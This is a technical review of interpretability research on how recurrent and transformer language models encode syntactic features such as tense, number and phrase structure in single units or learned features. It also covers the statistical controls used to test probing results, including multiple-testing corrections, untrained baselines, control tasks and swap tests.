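Karpathy and colleagues found by eye some memory cells that could hold a value for a long time. One cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed errors back only 100 characters. They suggest that the cell learned the pattern on shorter quotations and then generalised. Another cell worked as a counter. Its value started high on each line and fell a little with every character until the line ended.

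Sellam and colleagues used Luigi to repeat the search on C code, correlating the units of a 128-unit LSTM with dozens of automatically generated hypothesis functions. The LSTM predicted the next character correctly 64% of the time. Unit 53 followed comments and unit 127 followed parentheses. About ten other specialised units followed structures such as curly brackets, indentation and keywords like "struct" and "return". The remaining 90% or so of the units matched none of the functions well, so they may track patterns that the functions didn't cover, or matter only in combination.

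C code is an easy case for a single unit because characters mark its structure. A comment opens with /* and closes with */, so the unit only has to switch on at the first mark and off at the second. English phrases have no such marks, and the single units that DeepBase found in a translation encoder tracked punctuation and sentence length.

Single units track English noun phrases to some extent. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) trained 15 networks to translate from English, three for each of five target languages. This work appears in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, which also includes the tense experiment. In each encoder's top layer of 500 units, they looked for the unit that best predicted whether a word begins, continues or lies outside a noun phrase. The best unit's accuracy ranged from 64% to 79%. They don't report the accuracy of always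 guessing the most common answer, so it is unclear how good this is.

The 79% unit, from an English-to-Spanish network, is positive on the first word of a noun phrase and negative on the rest. The current word explains only 30% of the unit's variance and position in the sentence explains 1%, so most of its behaviour must depend on context. The start of a phrase is usually easier to recognise than its end.

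Networks of the same design can also differ in how much a feature is concentrated in one unit. Bau and colleagues scored single units on detecting words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. In 13 of the 15 networks, the best unit scored well above the second best, with F1 scores such as 0.72 against 0.26. The three English-to-French networks differed in their training sentences. In two of them the best unit scored clearly higher than the second best (0.60 against 0.27, and 0.61 against 0.35), but in the third the scores were close (0.37 against 0.35).

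### What a count of selected units measures

Sellam and colleagues counted the units behind a feature using DeepBase's L1 classifier, which drives the weights of unhelpful units to zero. In the upper layer of the OpenNMT encoder, it kept 372 of the 500 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or", "but") and 9 for full stops. It kept more units in the lower layer for most hypotheses.

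The order is plausible because a full stop is a single symbol and conjunctions are a handful of words, while verbs are thousands of different words in several forms. But the numbers do not directly measure how widely the network spreads a feature.

Changing the penalty strength λ alone can produce almost any number of selected units. With no penalty, the classifier would give some weight to nearly all 500 units for every label, and with a large enough penalty it would keep none. Sellam and colleagues do not give the strength they used. Gradient training, DeepBase's default, also tends to leave unneeded weights near zero rather than exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cutoff below which a weight counts as dropped.

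Correlations between units can make an L1-regularized classifier's count of the units that carry a feature too low or too high. L1 tends to keep only one of several similar units, so a feature that 50 units carry could get a count of 1. If one unit follows verbs but also picks up interference, the classifier may keep 40 others, called suppressors, only to subtract the interference.

The frequency of the label matters too. A classifier that ignores the activations and always predicts the label's overall frequency p has an average loss of

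−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

and the hidden units cannot save more than that. The sentences in this experiment averaged 24.2 words, so with one full stop each, p is about 4% and the most that the units can save is 0.17. If verbs made up an eighth of the words, the units could save up to 0.38. A weight costs the same for either label, so the classifier has less reason to add units for the rarer one, even if the network spreads both features equally widely.

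### Ranking units by a classifier's weights

A ranking avoids the hard line between selected and dropped units. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Fahim Dalvi, Nadir Durrani and colleagues ranked the units of translation encoders with two bidirectional LSTM layers, 2,000 units in total. They did the same for LSTM language models. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier, with an elastic net penalty, to predict a label such as each word's part of speech.
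2. For each part of speech, sort the units by the absolute size of their weights and take the top few that hold a small percentage of the total weight.
3. Pool these units across all parts of speech, then raise the percentage step by step, adding the new units to the end of the list each time.

The chosen strength of 0.00001 for both penalties lowered accuracy on English parts of speech from 94.0% to 93.4%. Raising the L1 penalty tenfold lowered accuracy to 90.9%, and raising it tenfold again lowered accuracy to 82.8%.

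To test a ranking, they kept only the units at the top or the bottom of the list and set all others to zero in the test data. They also trained new classifiers on the kept units alone. The accuracies for English parts of speech, in per cent, were:

| Network | Test | All units | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation encoder | Others set to zero | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 |
| Translation encoder | New classifier | 93.5 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
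| Language model | Others set to zero | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Language model | New classifier | 92.9 | 85.8 | 62.4 |

The tests that set units to zero were almost certain to favour the top of the list, because the classifier relies most on the units it weighted most heavily. The new classifiers are more informative. In the translation encoder, even the 200 lowest-ranked units supported 80.6% accuracy, so information about parts of speech is present nearly everywhere, though unevenly. Much of it may concern which word the network is reading, since looking up each word's usual tag gives 91.6% accuracy, only 1.9 points below the score for all 2,000 units.

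Averaged over all the labels, the top tenth of units beat the bottom tenth by 12.8 points in the translation encoders and 25.5 points in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation networks spread information more widely, but they note that the language models read in only one direction. If those models therefore had half as many units, a tenth of their units would be a smaller group.

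They counted the units that hold the top 25% of the weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units, full stops fewer than ten, and months of the year a couple. DeepBase's results rank the labels in the same order, but the counts differ. Verbs take 372 of 500 units under DeepBase's rule and several dozen of 2,000 under the 25% rule.

Unit 1902, one of the top-ranked units, is strongly positive on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative on past forms such as "misappropriated", so a search by correlation could miss it.

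Dalvi and colleagues also set units to zero inside the translation network itself. Removing units in order of their importance for parts of speech damaged translation less than removing the top units of a ranking made without linguistic labels. The units that best predict parts of speech are therefore not always the ones that translation depends on most.

### Ranking units without annotations

This second kind of ranking rests on the idea that networks trained separately for similar tasks will develop similar important units. Bau and colleagues tried several versions. The simplest scores unit i of network m by its strongest correlation with any unit j of any other network m′:

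MaxCorr(i, m) = max over j and m′ ≠ m of |ρ(i, j)|

where ρ is the correlation of the two units' activations on the same text. For one English-to-Spanish network, setting the top 50 of 500 units to zero lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3.

Many of the top-ranked units do not follow syntax. Position in the sentence explains 92% of the variance of the highest-ranked one. But in an English-to-Arabic network, Bau and colleagues found a unit that tends to be positive on present-tense verbs and negative on past-tense ones. It gets irregular forms such as "held" right, though it also responds weakly to nouns ending in "s", such as "videos". Similar units appeared in all the translation networks, with correlations as strong as 0.69. The strongest counterpart in three networks that only copy English had a correlation of 0.33, so translation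 seems to encourage a tense unit more than copying does.

To find out whether the decoder uses such units, Bau and colleagues set them to new values while the network was translating. For every source word with a given property, they changed the units that best predict the property and checked whether the matching word in the translation had changed. In English-to-Spanish translation, the best results were:

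| Change | Units set | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The success rates understate the tense unit's influence. The word kept only its original tense in 7% of past-tense cases and 8% of present-tense cases. In most other failures, it no longer matched any word with a tense. The best setting for changing past to present lowered BLEU by about 2 points.

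Bau and colleagues suspect that the network spreads number and gender over more units than tense, but changing more than five units did not help. Gender may also be hard to change because a Spanish noun usually has a fixed gender. The network therefore had to use a synonym, such as "partidos" instead of "partes" for "parties", and many nouns have no suitable synonym.

Some of the activation values were also extreme. An LSTM's activations lie between −1 and 1, but changing the tense of an example sentence required setting a unit to −20 in French and −50 in Chinese. These results show that the decoder responds to the unit, but they are weaker evidence of how much the unit matters at its normal values. In Spanish, the same sentence changed to the present tense at a value of 0, which is within the normal range.

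### Two number units and a syntax unit

The best evidence for a syntactic feature in a few units comes from a language model. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a network with two layers of 650 units, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia text to predict the next word. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Two units in the second layer stood out:

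| Subject and nearest noun | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy … car | 99.2% | – | – |
| boy … cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| boys … car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| boys … cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%. Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. No other unit's ablation consistently reduced accuracy to about chance when the two nouns differed in number.

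The result depended on the test sentences. On sentences from a corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A test on ordinary text would therefore have missed unit 988.

In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit made little difference, because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subject's number from the rest of the network when it read the subject. The classifier still worked a few words later, but by the second noun its predictions had reversed, because those units had switched to the new noun's number. Ten of these units are in the second layer, and setting all ten to zero hurt performance on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten. Removing units one at a time can therefore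 miss a feature that several units hold redundantly.

The two long-range units must keep the subject's number at some points and replace it at others. To find what controls them, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression with an L2 penalty to predict how many phrases are open at each word. The regression explained 85% of the variance on held-out text, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. Weights can be misleading when units are correlated, so they also set the whole group to zero. Accuracy fell on sentences with an intervening noun, in most cases by significantly more than when random groups of the same size were set to zero.

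One member of the group, unit 1150, becomes more active from the subject to the main verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when another verb comes in between. Its connections to the gates of the number units are among the strongest those units receive, and they suggest how it controls them. When unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates of both number units towards 1, so they keep their stored value, and their input gates towards 0, so they ignore new nouns. When it turns negative after the verb, the effect reverses and the number units can store a new subject.

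Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network has learned some syntax, because copying the number of the nearest noun would fail on these sentences. Their main findings also held for networks with the same design but different starting weights. However, most of their test sentences came from a few templates with a small vocabulary.

### A good ranking or a good classifier?

Dalvi and colleagues ranked units with a classifier, then tested the ranking with the same kind of classifier. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier.

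In tests of Dalvi's ranking and two others on multilingual BERT, the expected order (top-ranked units best, then randomly selected units, then bottom-ranked units) held in only about half of the cases. In the rest, the choice of classifier could affect the results more than the choice of units. One classifier did better partly because it memorised which label goes with which word. When the classifier was the same, though, the top-ranked units usually beat the bottom-ranked ones, so all three rankings contained some real information.

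Their other objection is that a unit can encode a feature that the network never uses. They changed the top-ranked units and counted how often the model predicted the same word with a different grammatical value, such as "made" instead of "makes". Setting units to zero did very little, and in most combinations they could remove 200 to 400 of the 768 units without changing the output. Shifting the units towards their average for the other value worked better. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 units produced the intended change 37% of the time, while setting the same 50 to zero never did.

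By this test, ranking units by difference of means usually gave better units than ranking them by Dalvi's classifier weights. For Spanish number in the last layer, the difference of means reached 40% with 80 units, while the classifier's ranking reached 23% with 150. The classifier's ranking did better on English tense in that layer, with 51% against 46%, but used twice as many units.

These objections apply most strongly to Dalvi's accuracy tests and to DeepBase's counts of 372, 62 and 9, which come entirely from classifier weights. The rough contrast between verbs and full stops probably holds, since two different rules both produce it, but the exact order and number of units are not very reliable. The objections apply less to the experiments on tense and number units, because those experiments changed the network's activations and measured its output.

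Antverg and Belinkov's results on interventions may not carry over to recurrent networks, which they did not test. Setting a single LSTM unit to zero was enough to reduce agreement accuracy to chance, while removing hundreds of units from multilingual BERT often had no effect.

### Units or learned features?

A network could also store a feature as a direction, a weighted combination of many units. The combination would then match the annotation even though no single unit did. Bau and colleagues found a hint of this in one translation encoder, where removing the top five directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, about as much as removing 50 single units. But those directions mostly identified specific words rather than syntax.

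Sparse autoencoders, the networks that re-express activations as many rarely active features, search for such directions automatically. Each activation vector x becomes approximately

x ≈ Σ_i f_i · v_i

where v_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) gives the usual reason for preferring them, which is that single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also works with such features. Since a feature produces one number per symbol, an inspection query could use features in place of hidden units.

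Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer. They looked for the smallest set of parts that preserves the model's preference for the correct verb when all other parts are fixed at their average values, and whose removal destroys that preference. About 200 single units were enough for nearly perfect results, no more than the number of sparse-autoencoder features needed. This weakens the case that syntax requires such features.

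Earlier comparisons made single units look worse, partly because of where researchers measured them. Each transformer layer contains a block that applies a nonlinear function to every unit separately and then mixes the results. Measuring units before the mixing instead of after made the sets of units needed about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each unit's influence closed the remaining gap.

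Sparse autoencoders also lose information, because their features only approximate the original activations. *RelP* (2025) reports that, in a smaller model, removing the part of the main hidden state that the features failed to capture severely disrupted agreement. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the usefulness of these autoencoders debated and compares their features with known concepts, each a pairing of a syntactic position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject. Standard autoencoders, which are trained without annotations, matched these concepts less well than autoencoders trained with the concepts as labels, as one would expect.

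The number of units behind a feature can change during training while the network's behaviour hardly changes. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of pythia-1b, a transformer with a billion parameters. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training, at first using a diffuse set of units. The set then shrank with little change in accuracy, until 18 units and a single attention head (a part that moves information between words) carried most of the effect. A count taken at one point in training may therefore not hold later.

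The annotation may also be narrower than the category that the network uses. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the units that respond most to each of 67 English syntactic phenomena in seven language models (*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*). Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun and the word it refers to involved overlapping units. A hypothesis function for subject-verb agreement alone would score such units too low, because they would also be active for the other kinds of agreement.

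All of this recent evidence comes from transformers. Arora and colleagues suggest that single units work well where the network applies a function to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role. An LSTM's gates and tanh function also act on each unit separately, and the number units are consistent with the suggestion, so it is reasonable to start with single units in an LSTM. If none matches, a user can train a sparse autoencoder and run the same query on its features, but this requires extra training and a larger table to score. An autoencoder with eight features per unit would turn a 500-unit layer into 4,000 columns.

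## Does a high score show that the network has learned the feature?

A high affinity score shows that activations and labels agree on the inspected text. That agreement can also come from chance, the words themselves, the classifier, or another feature that coincides with the hypothesis. Even a unit that does follow the feature may not affect the network's output. Researchers have developed a test for each of these possibilities, and DeepBase users can run several of them.

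### Luck

The largest setting in the DeepBase benchmark has 194,560 pairs of units and hypotheses. If no unit follows any hypothesis and a user tests each pair's correlation at the 5% significance level, about 9,700 pairs (194,560 × 0.05) would still appear significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that activation patterns can correlate with a feature the network has not learned. Even with random weights, BERT has many activation patterns that correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive. The title refers to a similar false result from 2009, when researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

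Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value (the probability that chance would produce so strong a match) below 0.05 / 194,560, or about 0.00000026. This keeps the risk of even one false positive to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most k × 0.05 / 194,560, and accepts every pair up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the accepted pairs are false. Exploratory studies often use it for this reason, according to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026).

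*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out, however, that the lenient procedure's guarantee requires positive dependence between the tests, while Bonferroni's holds under any dependence. Hidden units can correlate negatively as well as positively, so Bonferroni is the safer choice for inspection.

The Bonferroni correction also raises the significance threshold only slightly on a long text. If the benchmark's 890,880 symbols were independent, correlations stronger than about 0.002 would be significant without the correction, and those stronger than about 0.0055 would be significant with it. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a correlation above 0.8 here, although a user learns very little about such a score from its significance alone. With 300 independent observations, the thresholds rise to about 0.11 and 0.29, so corrections matter much more for small datasets and rare labels.

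Held-out data is a simpler safeguard. The user ranks all the pairs on one half of the text, keeps, for example, the best 20, and scores only those on the other half. This leaves 20 tests instead of 194,560, and the new scores do not have the upward bias that comes from selecting the top pairs. As with a classifier's folds, the two halves must not share any text.

For a group score, the usual approach is to shuffle the labels, train the classifier again and see how often it does as well as the original. With B shuffles, of which n match or beat the real score, the p-value is

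p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a classifier on a large language model's states beat all 200 shuffled runs from layer 16 onwards, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. That is enough for one hypothesis, but a user testing 190 hypotheses with Bonferroni's correction would need at least 3,799 shuffles for any of them to pass. For text, exchanging whole rows of labels between records is also better than shuffling single symbols, which breaks up phrases and makes the random labels unrealistically easy to beat.

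None of this shows that the selected units are the right ones, since an L1 classifier may have dropped others that predict just as well. A classifier may transfer to a second dataset even if the same procedure would choose different units there. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) therefore recommends running the selection on both datasets and comparing the units chosen.

### What an untrained network already carries

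A high score can be unrelated to training even when it isn't due to chance, so correcting for chance does not remove it. Sellam and colleagues compared the translation encoder with its untrained copy, and the L2 classifier had a high F1 score for full stops on both. The trained encoder did far better on verbs and phrases, and only the trained encoder had single units with high correlations.

An untrained recurrent network can score well because its random weights give each word a characteristic pattern of activations, mixed with traces of the words before it. A classifier can learn the pattern for one symbol, such as a full stop, more easily than the patterns for the thousands of words that count as verbs. Any single random unit is unlikely to match full stops, which would explain why the untrained model had a high group score without any high single-unit scores.

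The size of the gap between trained and untrained networks depends on how much text the classifier sees. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared two-layer LSTM encoders trained on 5 million English–German sentence pairs with encoders whose weights were random. They trained a classifier with one hidden layer on all, a tenth or a hundredth of a labelled *Wall Street Journal* corpus. For the lower recurrent layer, the accuracies in per cent were:

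| Label | Share of labelled text | Word's usual label | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 92.9 |
| CCG supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 91.6 |
| CCG supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| CCG supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 81.2 |

With all the labelled text, the translation encoder scores 20 points above a baseline that gives each word its usual CCG label, and an untrained encoder scores about 14 points above it. With 1% of the text, the untrained encoder falls below the baseline, while the translation encoder stays far above it.

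Zhang and Bowman suspected that a classifier with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from a hidden state. The classifiers did better with untrained encoders than with any trained one, so untrained encoders preserve the identity of neighbouring words best. Trained encoders must therefore do better on tags for some other reason, and Zhang and Bowman conclude that they capture real syntactic features.

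In their untrained encoders, too, the lower layer predicted part-of-speech tags better than the upper one (93.7% against 90.5%), a pattern that researchers had attributed to learning. The higher scores that DeepBase found for the lower layer of the translation encoder could therefore partly result from the design of stacked LSTMs. The upper layers of untrained networks were also better at recalling distant words, which supports the simpler explanation that higher phrases are easier to predict from deeper layers because those layers retain more of the surrounding words.

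The DeepBase tagging experiment trained its classifier on 4,823 sentences, close to Zhang and Bowman's 10% setting. Ten times as much text might have produced a smaller gap between the trained and untrained models. Reporting scores at several amounts of text is therefore more informative than picking one.

High scores can be misleading for transformers too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares part-of-speech classifiers on BERT with classifiers on 100 randomly reset copies of it, using 500 sentences. Only the middle layers scored significantly better than the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and is still there after random layers process them, so a score should be judged by how much the trained network adds.

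Comparing a trained network with a copy whose weights are all random measures the effect of all training, including the training of the word vectors. Keeping the trained word vectors in the copy and randomising only the recurrent weights measures what the recurrent layers learned to do with context. A user who wants to know whether an encoder has learned phrases needs the second comparison, because a trained word vector can already indicate that "flight" is a noun.

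It can also help to compare the network with something that could not have the feature. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained the same classifier on a much smaller language model that had never produced the behaviour under study. The classifier scored 0.72 there, compared with a peak of 0.87 on the large model and 0.5 for guessing, so a good part of the score came from the prompts themselves. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with the strongest possible classifier built from the surface text. For a query about verbs, that classifier could use the word and its neighbours but no activations.

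### How much does the classifier contribute?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test how much of a classifier's score could come from memorising words. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and keep that tag wherever the word occurs. "The" might always be tagged as a verb and "flight" always as a comma. A network cannot have learned these tags, so a classifier can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

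They call this a control task, and define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

They applied it to ELMo, a language model made of two bidirectional LSTM layers on top of word vectors. The results for part-of-speech tagging, in per cent, were:

| States | Classifier | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
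| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The classifier with 1,000 hidden units gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it learned the meaningless tags almost as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo has learned. Shrinking the hidden layer helped to restrain the classifier, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off inputs and units during training, did not.

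A powerful classifier can also build a feature that the network had not already computed. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the larger classifier often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. They suggest that this classifier combined evidence that the word was plural with evidence that it was a name, which the linear classifier was less able to do.

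The last two rows of the table show why a control task complements the untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang infer from the control task that layer 2 must encode something about part of speech. The untrained baseline alone would suggest that it has learned almost nothing, since layer 2 is only 0.3 points more accurate than an untrained LSTM. The classifier can recognise words more easily from the untrained LSTM, as its 75.7% accuracy on the control tags indicates, so layer 2 reaches about the same part-of-speech accuracy with less help from word identity.

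DeepBase's default classifier is linear, which is the better kind by this test, although a linear classifier still gets 71% of the control tags right. DeepBase's two built-in baselines, random labels and the most common label, do not measure memorisation. A user could easily add a control, since a function that looks up a random tag for each word is a valid hypothesis function. The control is less useful for networks that read characters, because there are only a few dozen symbols to memorise. On such networks, almost any classifier would get a near-perfect control score, and selectivity would be close to zero or negative for every feature.

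*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible model just memorises each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that queries a language model through a prompt scored 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on control tags. This made it the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests had pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the network's states. If the states identify each word, they supply some of the information needed for the control task.

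*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count includes the bits needed to describe the classifier, so it is higher when the classifier has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags. In Hewitt and Liang's setup, this measure did not require tuning the classifier's size by hand.

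Newer studies adapt the control to the most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. Probes on two language models still scored 0.28 and 0.26 higher than this control on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same control suits translation encoders because some of their units track position almost perfectly. English sentences often start with a noun phrase, so a position unit could get a modest score for "start of a noun phrase".

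The most direct way to guard against a classifier that has only memorised words is to test it on words absent from its training text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) lists this as a standard control, along with paraphrases and pairs of sentences built to mislead a classifier that relies on surface cues. For an inspection query, the user would split the vocabulary as well as the text, training the verb classifier on one set of words and scoring it on another.

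### Swapping one symbol

None of the controls so far can separate two features that always occur together, such as "this word is a coordinating conjunction" and "this word is 'and', 'or' or 'but'", because the hypothesis function returns the same row for both. If two features coincide in the text but could occur separately, the user has to write text in which one occurs without the other.

DeepBase automates this with a perturbation test. Sellam and colleagues give the example "He watched Rick and Morty", with a hypothesis function that marks conjunctions. The test proceeds as follows:

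1. Keep the words before "and" fixed and record the activations of the high-scoring units on "and".
2. Replace "and" with a word that has the same label, such as "or". The change in activation is the baseline change, Δ_b.
3. Replace "and" with a word that has a different label, such as "chicken". The change in activation is the treatment change, Δ_t.
4. Repeat this for many sentences, and check whether the two kinds of change form separate groups.

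If the units detect conjunctions in general, replacing "and" with "or" should barely change their activations, while replacing it with "chicken" should change them noticeably. If they detect only the word "and", both replacements should change their activations by a similar amount.

The last step uses the Silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups of points separate. For each change, let a be its average distance to the other changes in its own group, and b its average distance to the changes in the other group. Its score is

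s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the test averages s over all the changes. Suppose that one unit has baseline changes of 0 and 0.2, and treatment changes of 1.0 and 1.2. For the change of 0, a is 0.2 and b is 1.1, so s is 0.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.82. The average over all four is 0.80. If the groups overlapped completely, it would be around 0 or below.

To find out whether the test works, Sellam and colleagues needed a network whose units had a known function. They trained a 16-unit recurrent network to predict the next character in strings such as 0(1(2((44)))), and forced four of the units to follow a chosen hypothesis at the same time. The training loss was

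w · (distance of the four units from the hypothesis) + (1 − w) · (error in predicting the next character)

with w = 0.5 by default. They then ran an inspection with an L1 classifier, kept the units with weights above 15, and applied the perturbation test to them and to an equal number of random units.

For parentheses, the baseline swap replaced one parenthesis with the other, and the treatment swap replaced it with a digit. The selected units gave two clear groups, but the random units did not. This held for every value of w and every number of specialised units tested.

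For nesting level, none of the selected units did better than random ones. The researchers attribute this to the hypothesis being nearly identical to the network's own task. The network has to track the nesting level to predict the next character, so the information is probably spread over most of the 16 units. The selected units cannot pass the test if the others are just as good, because it compares the two groups.

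Some units had a high classifier score for the hypothesis "nesting level is 4", but a swap test suggested that they probably detect the character 4 instead. The baseline swap replaced the character 4 with another digit, which leaves the nesting level unchanged, and the treatment swap replaced it with an opening parenthesis. Both swaps changed the activations about equally. The classifier score did not reveal this problem because a 4 occurs only at level 4 in the training strings.

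A failed test can mean that the selected units follow something else or that every unit follows the hypothesis. When a test passes, the Silhouette score shows that the two groups of changes differ, but not that the treatment changes are larger. A unit would also pass if its activation changed a lot when one conjunction replaced another and hardly changed when "chicken" replaced a conjunction, so users should also compare the average size of each kind of change.

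The swapped text may also be unlike anything the network has read. "He watched Rick chicken Morty" is not English, and a 3 at nesting level 4 breaks the grammar that generated the strings, so a large change could be a reaction to an unexpected symbol. Suitable swaps are harder to find for phrases, because the test requires the labels of the preceding words to stay the same, and changing one word can change how those words are parsed.

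Sellam and colleagues call the known answers in this benchmark a weak form of ground truth, because a simple hypothesis may need only one of the four specialised units. They also tested only networks with 16 units, not the translation encoder. The earlier system, Luigi, had a stricter version of the idea, in which the user alters the data so that only the hypothesis under test changes.

### Features that the task does not need

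A unit can score highly on every test described so far even if the rest of the network does not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested for this in LSTM encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 pairs, so that tense could not help with the judgement. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

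A classifier then predicted tense from the hidden states, on text that contained both tenses. For an encoder that averages its hidden states over the sentence, the classifier was right 82.8% of the time when tense had been useless in training the encoder, and 82.9% when it had been useful. Guessing gives 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject (78.8% against 79.5%) and of the object (75.5% against 76.1%). No word associated with a label appeared in both the classifier's training and test text, so memorised words do not explain the scores.

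Much of the information came from the word vectors, which an earlier model had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same encoder from random word vectors and trained on the full set of pairs, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Accuracy was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

They then built an artificial task in which the answer was unambiguous. The network had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and they inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, yet a classifier could detect it from the hidden state well above chance. As they reduced the LSTM from 600 units to 10, its accuracy on the task hardly changed, but the classifier's accuracy on the c fell. A network with more units than its task requires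 seems to encode irrelevant information too.

Scores are hard to compare between networks of different sizes. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), classifiers could separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences on 13.4% of 67 datasets for Pythia-14m and on 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. Across 25 models, parameter count was the best predictor of success. Larger models may have learned more grammar, or they may have more room to keep distinctions that they rarely use.

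Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a low score can be more meaningful than a high one, because a network can't use information it does not have. *Excess Separability* is more cautious and treats a low score as weak evidence that the information is absent, since a linear classifier may miss information encoded in a more complicated form. The second view is safer for DeepBase's defaults. For example, Shi and colleagues' autoencoder reproduced passive sentences almost perfectly, but a classifier could not read voice from its states.

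#### Using a probe to change the prediction

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers on the internal vectors of a two-layer LSTM language model (650 units per layer) to predict whether the main verb should be singular or plural. They then used a classifier to change the model's states.

On sentences where the model preferred the correct verb form, a classifier on the upper layer's memory cells was right 91% of the time, averaged over words. Where the model preferred the wrong form, the classifier was right only 65% of the time. Its accuracy already differed between the two sets at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, which suggested that the model stored the subject's number badly from the start in the sentences it got wrong.

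They therefore paused the model just after the subject, and measured the classifier's error E against the correct answer. They moved the hidden states and memory cells slightly in the direction that reduces it,

h ← h − 0.5 · ∂E/∂h

c ← c − 0.5 · ∂E/∂c

and let the model read on. It then preferred the correct verb in 85.4% of ordinary sentences instead of 78.1%, and in 75.6% of grammatical but meaningless ones instead of 70.7%. The probabilities of the other words hardly changed.

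The effect is strong evidence that the model uses the direction the classifier found, but the sample is small. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine meaningless variants of each. With the correction, the model gets three more of the ordinary sentences right and 18 more of the 369 meaningless ones. The correction also relies on knowing the right answer, so it does not by itself offer a way to fix unseen sentences. A nudge of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control.

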